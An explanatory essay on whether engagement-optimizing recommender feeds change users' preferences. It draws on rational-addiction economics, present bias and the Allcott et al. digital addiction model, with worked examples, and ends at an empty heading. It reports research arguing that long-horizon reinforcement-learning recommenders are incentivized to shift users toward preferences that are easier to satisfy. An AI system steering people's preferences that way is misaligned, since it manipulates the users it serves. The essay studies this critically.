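# Can behavioural economics tell when engagement optimization manipulates preferences?

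## How a feed built for engagement can change what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the content each user sees. Such systems fill the opening screens of TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that 80% of nearly 97 billion viewing hours on Netflix came from titles on the personalized homepage.

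Most social media platforms rank content by predicted engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time and session length. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that companies may care whether users are happy and stay for years, but nobody has a good way to trace those outcomes to showing a particular post at a particular moment, whereas clicks can be measured immediately. Another essay from the institute adds that engagement matters commercially because session length and return visits are proxies for the attention that platforms sell to advertisers.

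A preference is what a person values, as distinct from what they do at a given moment. Engagement is behaviour, but a feed that alters behaviour for months may alter preferences too. A preference shift is any change in what a person values over time, whatever its cause. Many shifts are harmless, such as those that come with growing up or moving house. It is harder to tell when a shift caused by a feed leaves the person worse off. Behavioural economists study this question using models of habit and self-control. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, propose objectives that discourage a system from shifting people's preferences.

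### How the ranking works

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, divides the recommendation process into four steps. The system gathers eligible posts, collects signals about the posts and the user's past behaviour, predicts how the user would respond to each post, and ranks the posts. The predictions include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, screenshot it or click the X to dismiss it.

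To turn many predictions into one order, the system needs a formula. X (2026), the former Twitter, publishes the one behind its "For You" feed:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of an action, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and $w_i$ is the weight the company gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a block −100. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block then scores 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. The system sorts posts by score, after lowering the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly.

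The user's response then joins the record from which the system makes its next predictions. According to a calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves reactions to more than half a million videos. The models contain very little psychology and mostly predict a user's response from how people with similar records responded to similar posts. Although the method is strong in aggregate, its individual predictions are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

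In this loop, platforms deliberately show users some unfamiliar content to find out whether they like it. The same essay notes that this exploration may lead users to acquire new interests, so testing for a taste can also create one. Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* defines a user's "interests" as "a measure of what a user cares about", and the measure comes from past engagement and activity. If engagement goes up, the measured interest goes up too, whether or not the user cares any more than before.

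### The next click or the next month

A myopic system maximizes only the next response, while a long-horizon system maximizes the sum of responses over a long period. Suppose one video has a 50% chance of a view, after which the user leaves. A second has a 30% chance, but it opens a series, and a user who starts it watches three more episodes on average. The myopic system ranks the first video higher because it is more likely to get the next view. The long-horizon system ranks the second higher because it yields 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 expected views, compared with 0.5 for the first.

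The industry has been moving towards the longer view. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a method now running on several parts of Pinterest, the image-sharing site. It credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the session:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

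where $r_i$ is the value of the $i$-th event after the recommendation and $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks the credit for later events. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a save at the third step counts for 0.81 of a save at the first. The real target is retention, which arrives too late and too rarely to train on directly, so the team looked for early signs of it. Longer sessions were one: users whose sessions passed 20 minutes came back about 2.7 hours sooner, at the median, than users whose sessions did not. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. It also fits a contented user and a hooked one equally well.

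*RecoMind* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase its cumulative reward, and reports engagement gains on a live video platform. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training a system to maximise long-term reward creates an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Systems trained only for immediate reward can also shift preferences, though they have no such incentive.

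### Five reasons to watch more

Suppose a platform's log shows that Maria watched 20 minutes of video a day in January and 60 in June. At least five things could explain the increase.

The feed may have got better at finding what Maria already liked, without changing her tastes. She has restored old furniture for years, but her January feed was full of celebrity gossip, and by June it had good videos about veneer. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), all Netflix employees or paid contractors at the time, estimate how much this kind of matching affects viewing on Netflix. They compared users to whom the system recommended a title with average users to whom it did not, and split the difference in viewing into three parts. About 51% reflected the first group's greater inclination to watch the title anyway, 42% arose because recommendations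 have more effect on well-chosen users, and only 7% came from the effect of showing the title to an average user. Their model also implies that random recommendations would cut engagement by only 16%, far less than the share of viewing that starts on the homepage might suggest.

Maria may instead have learned something about the content. She had assumed that hour-long lectures on Roman history would bore her, but the feed kept suggesting one, and she found that they don't. She values a well-told story as much as before, and now knows that a lecture can offer one. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) isolated this effect on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each of over 1,000 users, the experimenters randomly sorted films that the site might have recommended into three groups. Users went on to watch 1.2%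 of the films that were left alone, about 1.4% of those that a survey only brought to their attention, and about 3% of those that the site recommended. Where users had been unsure about a film, the recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's own prediction. MovieLens has nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so the experiment shows that recommendations can inform people, but not how far a commercial feed does so.

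Maria's habit may have grown. She began by opening the app on the bus and now opens it at every pause in the day. Economists describe this with a habit stock, which is accumulated past use that raises the value of using more now, so her use in January contributes to her use in June. Whether a growing habit is a preference shift depends partly on how economists define preferences. Maria values an evening's scrolling more in June than she did in January, but a single unchanging rule that includes past use as an input can describe her in both months.

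The feed may have become more tempting. Temptation is extra pull towards use that a person feels in the moment and that is absent from choices made in advance. Maria plans to watch one clip before bed but keeps watching for an hour, much like the phone user in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), a news explainer on social media feeds. People can also value something that doesn't tempt them. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour "Lawrence of Arabia" from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there were few tempting alternatives.

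Lastly, Maria's values or her beliefs about the world may have changed. She came for furniture, the feed led her to videos about living with few possessions, and she now finds her old wish for a bigger house a little silly. Public worry centres on more disturbing cases. eNCA cites research by Movember, a men's health charity, which found that social media led young men from posts about workouts and sport to violent, extreme content whether they wanted it or not. This finding concerns what the men saw, and other evidence is needed to show that the content changed their values.

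### Why the log does not settle it

A stylized rule makes the difficulty plain. Say that Maria watches item $x$ at time $t$ whenever

$$q_t(x) + h S_t + \tau_t(x) > w_t$$

where $q_t(x)$ is how much she expects to value the item, $S_t$ is her habit stock, $h$ is the strength of its effect, $\tau_t(x)$ is temptation, and $w_t$ is the value of the best other use of her time. Better matching changes which $x$ she sees. Learning about content alters $q_t$, and so does a change in values. Habit works through $S_t$ and temptation through $\tau_t$. The log holds the item and the fact that she watched it, which reveals only that the left side exceeded the right. A rise in any term on the left leaves the same entry. So does a fall in $w_t$, perhaps because her evening class ended.

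More logs of the same kind don't help much. Economists have long struggled with a simpler version of the problem. If someone watches a lot on both Monday and Tuesday, Monday's viewing may have caused Tuesday's, or the person may just have a lasting taste for watching. Zielnicki and colleagues model how tastes evolve with viewing history but do not try to distinguish these two explanations. They also decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to users. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, finds a similar problem in a single choice, since a person may watch one video instead of another because it was eye-catching, while having no preference between them.

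To separate the terms, researchers have to change one of them deliberately or ask the user, and the MovieLens experiment did both. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested for habit by paying people to cut their social media use for a while and checking whether use stayed low afterwards. It tested for self-control problems by letting people set limits on their future screen time. Changes in values are harder to detect because $q_t$ mixes what Maria cares about with what she expects a video to be like.

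### Shift, harm and manipulation

Even if we knew everything that had changed in Maria, we would still need a welfare criterion, a rule for deciding whether a person is better or worse off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) frames the choice for designers as one between what users choose and what makes them better off. People's own answers give some support to each. In a policy brief also called "Digital addiction", Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that many people report spending more time on social media than they would prefer. Yet in a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people, cited by eNCA, only one in five said they would switch off personalized recommendations if they could. These answers are compatible, since someone can want a personalized feed and also want to spend less time on it. We would still have to decide how much each answer should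 count in a welfare criterion.

Whether Maria's preferences changed, whether the feed left her worse off, and whether anyone manipulated her are three separate questions. If the feed gave her a love of opera that she is glad to have, her preferences changed and she lost nothing. If she scrolls until one in the morning and regrets it at seven, she may be losing sleep though her preferences haven't changed. Suppose the app sends her a false message that a friend is waiting for her reply, and this leads her to a video she enjoys. Many people would call that manipulation, even though her preferences didn't change and she had a pleasant evening.

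Proposals often fail to separate these questions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, treats preference change as natural and is concerned about large or rapid shifts driven mainly by a system, "especially when they leave the person worse off". The word "especially" leaves it unclear whether a large shift is still a problem when it doesn't leave the person worse off.

Economists who see habits as choices hold that a person who foresees a habit and acquires it anyway has judged it worthwhile, and they respect that judgement. Others apply the long-run criterion, which measures welfare by a person's advance plans rather than momentary choices. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) take a similar approach in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treating the preferences of the forward-looking self as the person's actual ones. A more cautious school relies only on choices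 that stay consistent across circumstances and withholds judgement elsewhere. In AI alignment, Carroll and colleagues propose lowering a system's score when users' preferences move away from a baseline, the course of preferences with which one compares the system's influence. Other researchers doubt that any single objective can handle preferences that change. One philosophical view, which *Recommended Selves* applies to feeds, defines manipulation by its method, as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

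Much of the disagreement is about whether to rely on Maria's judgement as she reaches for the phone, when she plans her week, or in June, when she looks back with tastes that the feed may have helped to form. People also disagree about whether to compare her new tastes with those she had in January or with those she would have developed with a random feed, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change. The rest of the disagreement is over evidence about how much of her extra 40 minutes goes against her own plans and whether feeds change what people value or only what they do.

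## The view that habits are choices: rational addiction

Maria's viewing went from 20 minutes a day to 60 in six months. One school of economists, which formed around Gary Becker at the University of Chicago, holds that people who foresee a habit and take it up anyway have made a choice like any other. To these economists, Maria's increase is no more a sign of harm than a pianist practising longer every year. They began with a stronger claim, that habits like hers involve no change of taste at all.

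### Stable tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Acquired tastes seem to be a counterexample. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, for instance, had written that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that a listener values the appreciation of music, which she produces from listening time and "consumption capital", the skill and knowledge left by earlier listening. As her capital grows, each hour of listening yields more appreciation, while her desire for appreciation stays the same.

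Suppose Maria's feed starts playing her jazz. In January an hour of it gives her one unit of appreciation, and by June it gives her two, so each unit now takes 30 minutes. If needing less time per unit leads her to want three units, she listens for 90 minutes. If she wants only one and a half, she listens for 45, and her listening time falls even though she gets more out of jazz. The early hours are partly an investment. She may sit through records she barely enjoys because they will make later ones better.

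Stigler and Becker call this a beneficial addiction. In a harmful one, such as heroin, use reduces the capital, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. A user who badly wants euphoria may then take more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. Compulsive scrolling could work the same way. Maria might now need to scroll for 60 minutes to get the relief from boredom that 20 minutes once gave her.

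Viewing time can therefore rise in both cases. Stigler and Becker thought that economists could distinguish them by looking at price, because people would respond strongly to the price of a beneficial addiction and weakly to that of a harmful one. Becker's later work weakens the case for this test, since it implies that long-run demand for strongly addictive goods of either kind is especially responsive to price.

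An article in Mises Daily, an online economics magazine, objects that Stigler and Becker have defined changes in taste out of existence. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains. That is a reasonable way to choose a research strategy, but it can't settle whether a feed changed what Maria values. If every acquired taste counts as capital, then no feed could ever shift a preference. The theory is more useful for asking whether the capital she has acquired is worth what she gave up for it.

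### Weighing the future cost

Becker and Murphy built a full model of that decision in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). By "rational" they mean that a person follows a consistent plan to maximize utility, or satisfaction, over time. They define addiction broadly. A person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more later, so jogging, religion, work and television can all qualify.

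The model rests on the habit stock. In a common version that divides time into periods,

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)S_t + c_t$$

where $S_t$ is the stock, $c_t$ is current use and $\delta$ is the share of the stock that fades each period. If Maria watches 20 minutes a day and half the stock fades daily, the stock settles at 40. The stock has two effects. It raises the value of using more now, which is reinforcement. In a harmful addiction it also lowers her utility at any given level of use, which is tolerance.

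A forward-looking person therefore faces what Becker and Murphy call the full price, meaning the market price plus the money value of the future cost. For a beneficial habit the future effect is a gain, and it reduces the full price. As a harmful stock grows, use becomes more attractive but its full price rises too. Becker and Murphy show that a habit builds on itself only if

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

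Here $\alpha_{cS}$ is the strength of reinforcement, $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how quickly damage mounts as the stock grows, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. A high $\sigma$ makes the condition easier to meet, so impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions.

### A price rise announced in advance

Suppose Maria chooses how many hours a day to spend on an app in January ($x_1$) and in February ($x_2$). The app is free in January and costs $p$ dollars an hour in February. For a typical day in each month, her utility in dollars is

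$$u_1 = 3x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2$$

$$u_2 = (3-p)x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + 0.5\,x_1x_2 - 3x_1$$

The numbers are invented. The first January hour gives her $2.50 of enjoyment, the second $1.50, and further hours less. The term $0.5\,x_1x_2$ represents reinforcement, because each January hour makes every February hour worth 50 cents more. The last term represents harm. Each January hour leaves her $3 worse off in February, for example through lost sleep and neglected friends. She maximizes $u_1 + u_2$.

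With no charge, her best plan is 2 hours in January and 4 in February. Each January hour adds $0.50 of enjoyment to each of the 4 February hours, or $2 in total, but has a future cost of $3. The net future cost is $1, so she stops at 2 hours in January, when another hour is worth only $1 to her.

Now the company announces in January that it will charge $1.50 an hour from February. Maria plans to use the app for only 2 hours a day once the charge starts, so an hour in January adds just $1 to her later enjoyment. The net future cost of that hour rises to $2, and she stops after 1 hour, which halves her January use even though the app is still free.

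| | January, no charge coming | January, charge announced | February, no charge | February, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria foresees the habit | 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Maria ignores the habit | 3 hours | 3 hours | 4.5 hours | 3 hours |

If Maria ignored the habit, she would use the app for 3 hours in January whatever the company announced. Her past use would still raise her later use, so we can't tell from reinforcement whether she looked ahead. Becker and Murphy therefore present the response to an expected price rise as a major way to distinguish rational addiction from myopic habit.

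Studies that find a habit stock in viewing data do not usually run this test. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a similar utility function to two sets of short-video records and found reinforcement in both, which they interpret as addiction. Their stock is the viewing time accumulated within a session, and they measure utility by combining predicted clicks with the share of each video watched. A contented jazz listener whose enjoyment grows with listening could produce the same pattern, and the study does not show whether viewers anticipated the reinforcement.

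Most tests of rational addiction have used cigarettes. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated that a 10% price rise lasting one period cuts smoking in the period before it by about 0.7%. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, doubted that smokers could have known about price rises that early, because legislators had enacted only eight of 160 changes in American state cigarette taxes as much as a year ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for separate trends in each state, the effect of future taxes in the annual data changed sign. They looked instead at the months between a tax rise becoming law and taking effect, using smoking reports from the birth records of millions of mothers. Smoking fell in those months, but cigarette sales rose, probably because people were stocking up. People can't stockpile time on a social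 media feed, so the test should be cleaner there, though users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment barely cut back in advance.

Even a clear response would rule out only complete disregard for the future. Gruber and Köszegi show that people with self-control problems can respond in the same way. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan point out that the evidence on smoking fits two models with radically different implications for welfare. Passing the test is therefore necessary for the Chicago view but can't establish it.

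### When a habit does no harm

If Maria foresees the habit, blocking the app makes her worse off. With no charge, the app is worth $6 to her over the two days, and blocking it on both would leave her with nothing. Blocking it only in January, to stop the habit from forming, would leave her with $4.50. Stigler and Becker likewise conclude that heroin users who accurately anticipated the consequences are better off than if someone had prevented them from using it. "Harmful" describes the stock's effect on later utility and does not mean that the user was unwise.

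On this view, a habit alone does not justify intervention by a third party, but false or missing information might, and so might harm to other people. Stigler and Becker's account of advertising allows for the first, since an advertiser can raise demand by making people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they get more from a product. Becker (2010), in *On Consumer Competence*, applied both standards to obesity. He accepted public information about health risks but opposed taxes on computer games and television. He argued that the costs to taxpayers were modest and that the taxes would also fall on the large majority who were not obese. The same argument would count against taxing every user of a feed to help those who use it badly.

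Becker accepted that people sometimes make mistakes. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (Becker, 2007), he argued that adults usually know their own interests better than officials do, that officials have the same mental weaknesses as everyone else, and that people get better at choosing by being free to make bad choices. In response to evidence that high cigarette taxes make smokers happier, he argued that if that were true, smokers should lobby for higher taxes, and he knew of no case in which they had.

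This verdict is narrow because it only compares having the app with not having it. Suppose an earlier version of the app had cost Maria only $1.50 in February for each January hour. She would have used it for 4 hours a day in January and 5 in February, and it would have been worth $10.50 to her. A redesign that doubled the later cost would leave her $4.50 worse off, even though she foresaw everything and chose to keep using the app. Stigler and Becker similarly note that a technology that reduced heroin's harmful effects would leave users even better off. A defender could reply that competition will supply gentler feeds if users want them. Posner, a judge who shared a blog with Becker, argued similarly that if borrowers would be happier with a cooling-off period on loans, some lenders would offer one unprompted. For feeds, this depends on whether users can tell how habit-forming each one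 is and can switch without losing touch with their friends.

### Unhappy users and failed resolutions

Many people who scroll compulsively are miserable and say they want to stop. Becker and Murphy argue that addicts' unhappiness often comes first. A divorce or the loss of a job can lower someone's utility while making an addictive good more attractive, and that person would be even unhappier without it. If Maria began scrolling late at night after a breakup, we could not conclude from her low mood that the feed caused it.

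Becker and Murphy treat failed attempts to quit as experiments. Stopping is painful in the short run, and a person may have to try several methods before finding one that makes the pain bearable. They compare smokers who say that they want to quit but can't to single people who say that they want to marry but can't. Both will act once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. Gruber and Köszegi doubt this explanation because American smokers tried to quit once every eight and a half months on average, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. They find it implausible that anyone would learn so slowly.

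### When the user didn't see it coming

This conclusion depends entirely on foresight. If Maria ignores the habit, she uses the app for 3 hours in January and 4.5 in February, and her total is about $5.63 instead of $6. By the model's own standard, she is 37 cents worse off, and a larger later cost would increase the loss.

Becker and Murphy's main evidence for foresight is that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. This shows that many people act on news of a distant danger. But people can believe that smoking causes cancer and still be wrong about how easily they will quit. Gruber and Köszegi cite figures showing that 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected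 to quit were no less likely to be smoking five years later than those who didn't. By contrast, the social media users whom Allcott and colleagues studied correctly predicted how far a temporary cut in use would carry over into later weeks. But they were adults with long experience of the apps, which new users lack.

Another difficulty is that Becker and Murphy count people as rational however heavily they discount the future. Even someone who ignores the future entirely qualifies, though Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether such a person should be called rational. Saying that this person had judged the habit worthwhile would mean little.

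The objection is strongest for children. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, which tests Becker and Murphy's model on separate age groups, reports that younger smokers behave much more myopically than older ones. Becker and Murphy point out that smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, although the health risks lay decades ahead. Many of those men would have decided whether to smoke in their teens, but the figure is weak evidence about a 13-year-old with a phone. Defenders can concede the point about children without abandoning their position on adults. Becker's case against paternalism is about adults, and Posner says paternalism makes perfectly good sense for children.

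However, Becker and Murphy accept that peer pressure in adolescence can leave a rational person permanently addicted, because a temporary push can carry the stock past a threshold beyond which it keeps growing. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later treated past experience and social influence as two basic kinds of capital. Suppose Maria reaches February with a 3-hour habit that she formed before she could judge it. Her best choice is now 4.5 hours a day, which gives her about $1.13. Without the app she would be at −$9, so taking it away would hurt her badly. If she had never formed the habit, she would be at $4.50. Her decision to keep scrolling is a good reason not to take the app away abruptly, but it isn't evidence that the feed was good for her when she was 13.

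## The view that plans are the standard: self-control problems and habit formation

In the afternoon Maria decides to watch one clip before bed, but at midnight she is still watching. This can't happen in Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction, which assumes that people always carry out their plans. Many behavioural economists keep most of the model, including the habit stock, but drop that assumption and judge what Maria does by what she planned. Under the long-run criterion, she is worse off for whatever she watches beyond what she wanted in advance.

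### Why people override their own plans

In the standard economic model, people discount the future at a constant rate, so they rank two future dates the same way whenever someone asks them. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a different pattern, which he called quasi-hyperbolic. Utility in the present period and the periods after it carries the weights

$$1,\ \beta\delta,\ \beta\delta^2,\ \beta\delta^3,\ \ldots$$

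Here $\delta$ is ordinary patience, and $\beta$, when it is below 1, shrinks everything that isn't happening now.

Suppose an hour of late-night video gives Maria 10 units of enjoyment and leaves her 12 units worse off the next day, with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 1$ (all the numbers for Maria are invented). In the afternoon both lie ahead, so the enjoyment counts as 7 and the loss as 8.4, and she plans to go to sleep. At 11 p.m. the enjoyment counts as 10 while the loss still counts as 8.4, so she watches. She has learned nothing new since the afternoon. This is time inconsistency, which means choosing differently in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. With $\beta = 1$ she would go to sleep as planned.

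Laibson models such a person as a series of selves, each in control for one period and trying to influence the next. Such a person will value a commitment device, which is a way to restrict their own later choices. Laibson's main example is wealth that is hard to spend quickly, such as a pension or a house. Wealth of this kind made up over two-thirds of the domestic assets of American households in 1994. He suggests that financial innovation may have made people worse off by making their money too easy to get at. Phones may have had a similar effect by making entertainment easier to get at, since a DVD took days to arrive by post while a feed opens in a second.

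### Foreseeing the temptation

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) distinguishes naive people, who expect to stick to their plans, from sophisticated people, who know that they won't. Sophisticated people don't always do better than naive ones.

In one of their examples, a person has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and $\beta$ is one half. Someone without present bias waits for the last film. A naive person also plans to wait, but on the third Saturday she compares 8 now with half of 13, and she goes. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 now with half of 8 and go then. On the first Saturday she therefore compares 3 now with half of 5, and she sees the worst film.

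Awareness helps when the cost comes first. If each person has to miss one of the same four films to write a report, the naive person keeps putting the report off and misses the best film, while the sophisticated person misses only the one worth 5. Scrolling is more like the coupon, because the pleasure comes first. Maria may well reason that she will end up on her phone at midnight anyway, so she might as well start now.

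Even so, *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) concludes that in realistic settings, self-control problems plausibly cause severely harmful addictions only when people are partly unaware of those problems.

### Self-control problems in the rational addiction model

Gruber and Köszegi put $\beta$ into Becker and Murphy's model. The effect is easy to see with Maria's two-month app, where each January hour makes every February hour worth 50 cents more but also does 3 dollars of harm in February. Before January, she would plan to use the app for 2 hours a day that month. Now let $\beta$ be two-thirds. When January comes, she counts only two-thirds of what an hour will do to her February, and she stops where

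$$3 - x_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(3 - 0.5\,x_2)$$

Since her February use will be $x_2 = 3 + 0.5x_1$, she uses the app for 2.4 hours in January. If the company announces the February charge of $1.50 an hour, her January use falls to 1.8 hours, though she would have planned 1 hour. She responds to the price rise in advance, as a rational addict would, but still uses the app more than she planned.

The part of February's harm that Maria leaves out in January is an internality, a harm that people do to their future selves and fail to take into account. Gruber and Köszegi argue that a cigarette tax should cover internalities as well as the harm that smokers do to others. They value the harm that a pack of cigarettes does to the smoker at $30.45 in lost life expectancy alone. With a modest self-control problem ($\beta = 0.9$ from one month to the next), smokers neglect a tenth of that, or about $3. The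 best tax is somewhat lower, because smokers who know their weakness already smoke less to make later restraint easier, but they still conclude that it should be at least a dollar or so.

They also answer Posner's claim that the market will supply restraint to people who want it. They point out that if one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would have a financial incentive to sell a drug that relieved the pain.

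### A model of digital addiction

Allcott and colleagues adapted these ideas to social media. In their model, $x_t$ is Maria's use in period $t$ and $s_t$ is her habit stock, which follows the rule

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

where $\rho$, which is less than 1, is the share that survives into the next period. Her utility in dollars is

$$u_t = \frac{\eta}{2}x_t^2 + \zeta x_t s_t + \varphi s_t + (\xi_t - p_t)\,x_t$$

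The first term, with $\eta$ below zero, makes each further hour worth less than the one before. The second term is reinforcement, with strength $\zeta$. The third is the direct effect of the stock on her life, and $\varphi$ can be positive (she has made friends) or negative (she can't concentrate). $\xi_t$ is the basic appeal of the app, and $p_t$ is its price per hour.

In advance, Maria wants to maximize this utility, but in the moment she chooses as if it were $u_t + \gamma x_t$, where $\gamma$ is temptation in dollars per hour. Allcott and colleagues chose this form because it gives predictions similar to those of Laibson's discounting and is simpler to estimate for a single tempting good. Maria expects her future temptation to be $\tilde\gamma$, which is zero if she is fully naive and equal to $\gamma$ if she is fully sophisticated.

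The last part of the model is projection bias, which means choosing as if one's future tastes will match today's. Allcott and colleagues mention a study that found people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day. In their model, Maria values future use partly with the habit stock she predicts and partly with the one she has now, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the present one. Unlike a naive person, who mispredicts her own behaviour, a person with this form of projection bias can predict her habit correctly and still ignore it when she picks up the phone. Participants in the experiment behaved roughly this way, with an estimated $\alpha$ of about 0.9. With no projection bias and no temptation, the model becomes Becker and Murphy's.

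### How habit amplifies temptation

Take someone who ignores habit formation entirely when choosing ($\alpha = 1$). She keeps watching until another moment adds nothing to what she feels right now:

$$\eta x + \zeta s + \xi - p + \gamma = 0$$

If her use is steady, so is her stock, and the rule for the stock gives $s = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}x$. Substituting this and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{\xi - p + \gamma}{-\eta - \zeta\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

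The denominator has to be positive. Otherwise the habit feeds on itself so strongly that use never settles.

Let $\eta = -1$, $\zeta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Habit lowers the denominator from 1 to 0.5, so temptation adds $2\gamma$ to daily use instead of $\gamma$. If $\xi - p$ is 1, Maria watches for 2 hours a day without temptation. Suppose a redesign adds temptation worth 25 cents an hour, and each period is a day. She watches for 2.25 hours on the first day, about 2.31 on the second and 2.36 on the third, and eventually 2.5. Half of the total increase comes from the habit that forms in response to the temptation, and someone who measured only the first day would miss it.

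Removing temptation should have the reverse effect, with use falling further over time. But in the experiment, the effect of screen-time limits shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits.

### What temptation costs

The cost is easiest to work out without habit ($\zeta = \varphi = 0$). Maria's plan is to stop when another hour is worth just what she pays for it. Temptation carries her $\gamma/|\eta|$ hours further. The first extra minute costs her almost nothing, since she was nearly indifferent to it, but the net value of further use falls steadily and has reached $-\gamma$ an hour by the time she stops. The loss is a triangle:

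$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{|\eta|}\cdot\gamma = \frac{\gamma^2}{2|\eta|}$$

With $\eta = -1$ and temptation of 25 cents an hour, she uses her phone 15 minutes a day more than she planned and loses about 3 cents a day. Doubling the temptation doubles the extra time but quadruples the loss. Many people could therefore use their phones somewhat more than they planned and lose little, while a few with strong temptation lose a lot.

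With habit, the triangle no longer measures the whole loss, because tonight's use changes the value of later use and also affects Maria's life directly through $\varphi$. Allcott and colleagues could not estimate $\varphi$, so they say they can't do a full welfare analysis. They note that after months of lighter use, people might have more peace of mind or might regret losing touch with friends online.

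Projection bias adds to the criterion's problems, because people can overlook habit formation even when they plan. Suppose Maria's feed offers a series on cabinetmaking. In the afternoon she thinks that another half-hour of it tonight would be worth 25 cents less to her than sleep, so she plans to skip it. She doesn't take into account that the half-hour would also add 40 cents to her enjoyment of later episodes. If she gives in to temptation and watches, she breaks her plan and is 15 cents better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin allow for this by defining the long-run perspective as what people would wish about their future behaviour if they were fully informed. This fixes the criterion, but an economist who uses it can no longer infer Maria's welfare from her plans alone.

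### A test for design features

In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues apply the long-run criterion to features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. They call a feature addictive if users, choosing in advance, would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. They call it engaging if it entertains users in a way that makes them want to allow themselves more time on the app. Both kinds can increase the time people spend on an app. In the model, an engaging feature raises $\xi$ and an addictive one raises $\gamma$.

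Real features may do both. Without habit, the app's total value to Maria at the level she actually uses it is

$$W = \frac{(\xi - p)^2 - \gamma^2}{2|\eta|}$$

The table shows two versions of autoplay, again with $\eta = -1$. Both raise $\xi - p$ from 1 to 1.1, because not having to press a button is pleasant. They differ in how much temptation they add.

| | Temptation per hour | Daily use | Daily value to Maria | Value if she expects no temptation |
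|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoplay | 25 cents | 1.25 hours | 46.9 cents | 50.0 cents |
| Milder autoplay | 50 cents | 1.6 hours | 48.0 cents | 60.5 cents |
| Stronger autoplay | 60 cents | 1.7 hours | 42.5 cents | 60.5 cents |

If Maria foresees her temptation, she will reject the stronger version and keep the milder one. The milder version then counts as engaging, although it doubles her temptation and she would gain more from the same convenience without that increase. To detect this, a regulator would have to offer her more options than autoplay and no autoplay.

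A more serious problem is that a fully naive Maria, in the last column, expects no temptation and so welcomes both versions, including the one that makes her worse off. The test works only as far as users can foresee their own weakness, and O'Donoghue and Rabin's work on addiction suggests that those who can't are harmed most. Participants in the experiment underestimated their temptation by about a quarter, so the test is usable for adults like them but biased in the platforms' favour. Letting people use a feature for some weeks before asking whether they want it for the next month would help.

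### Why the planner should decide

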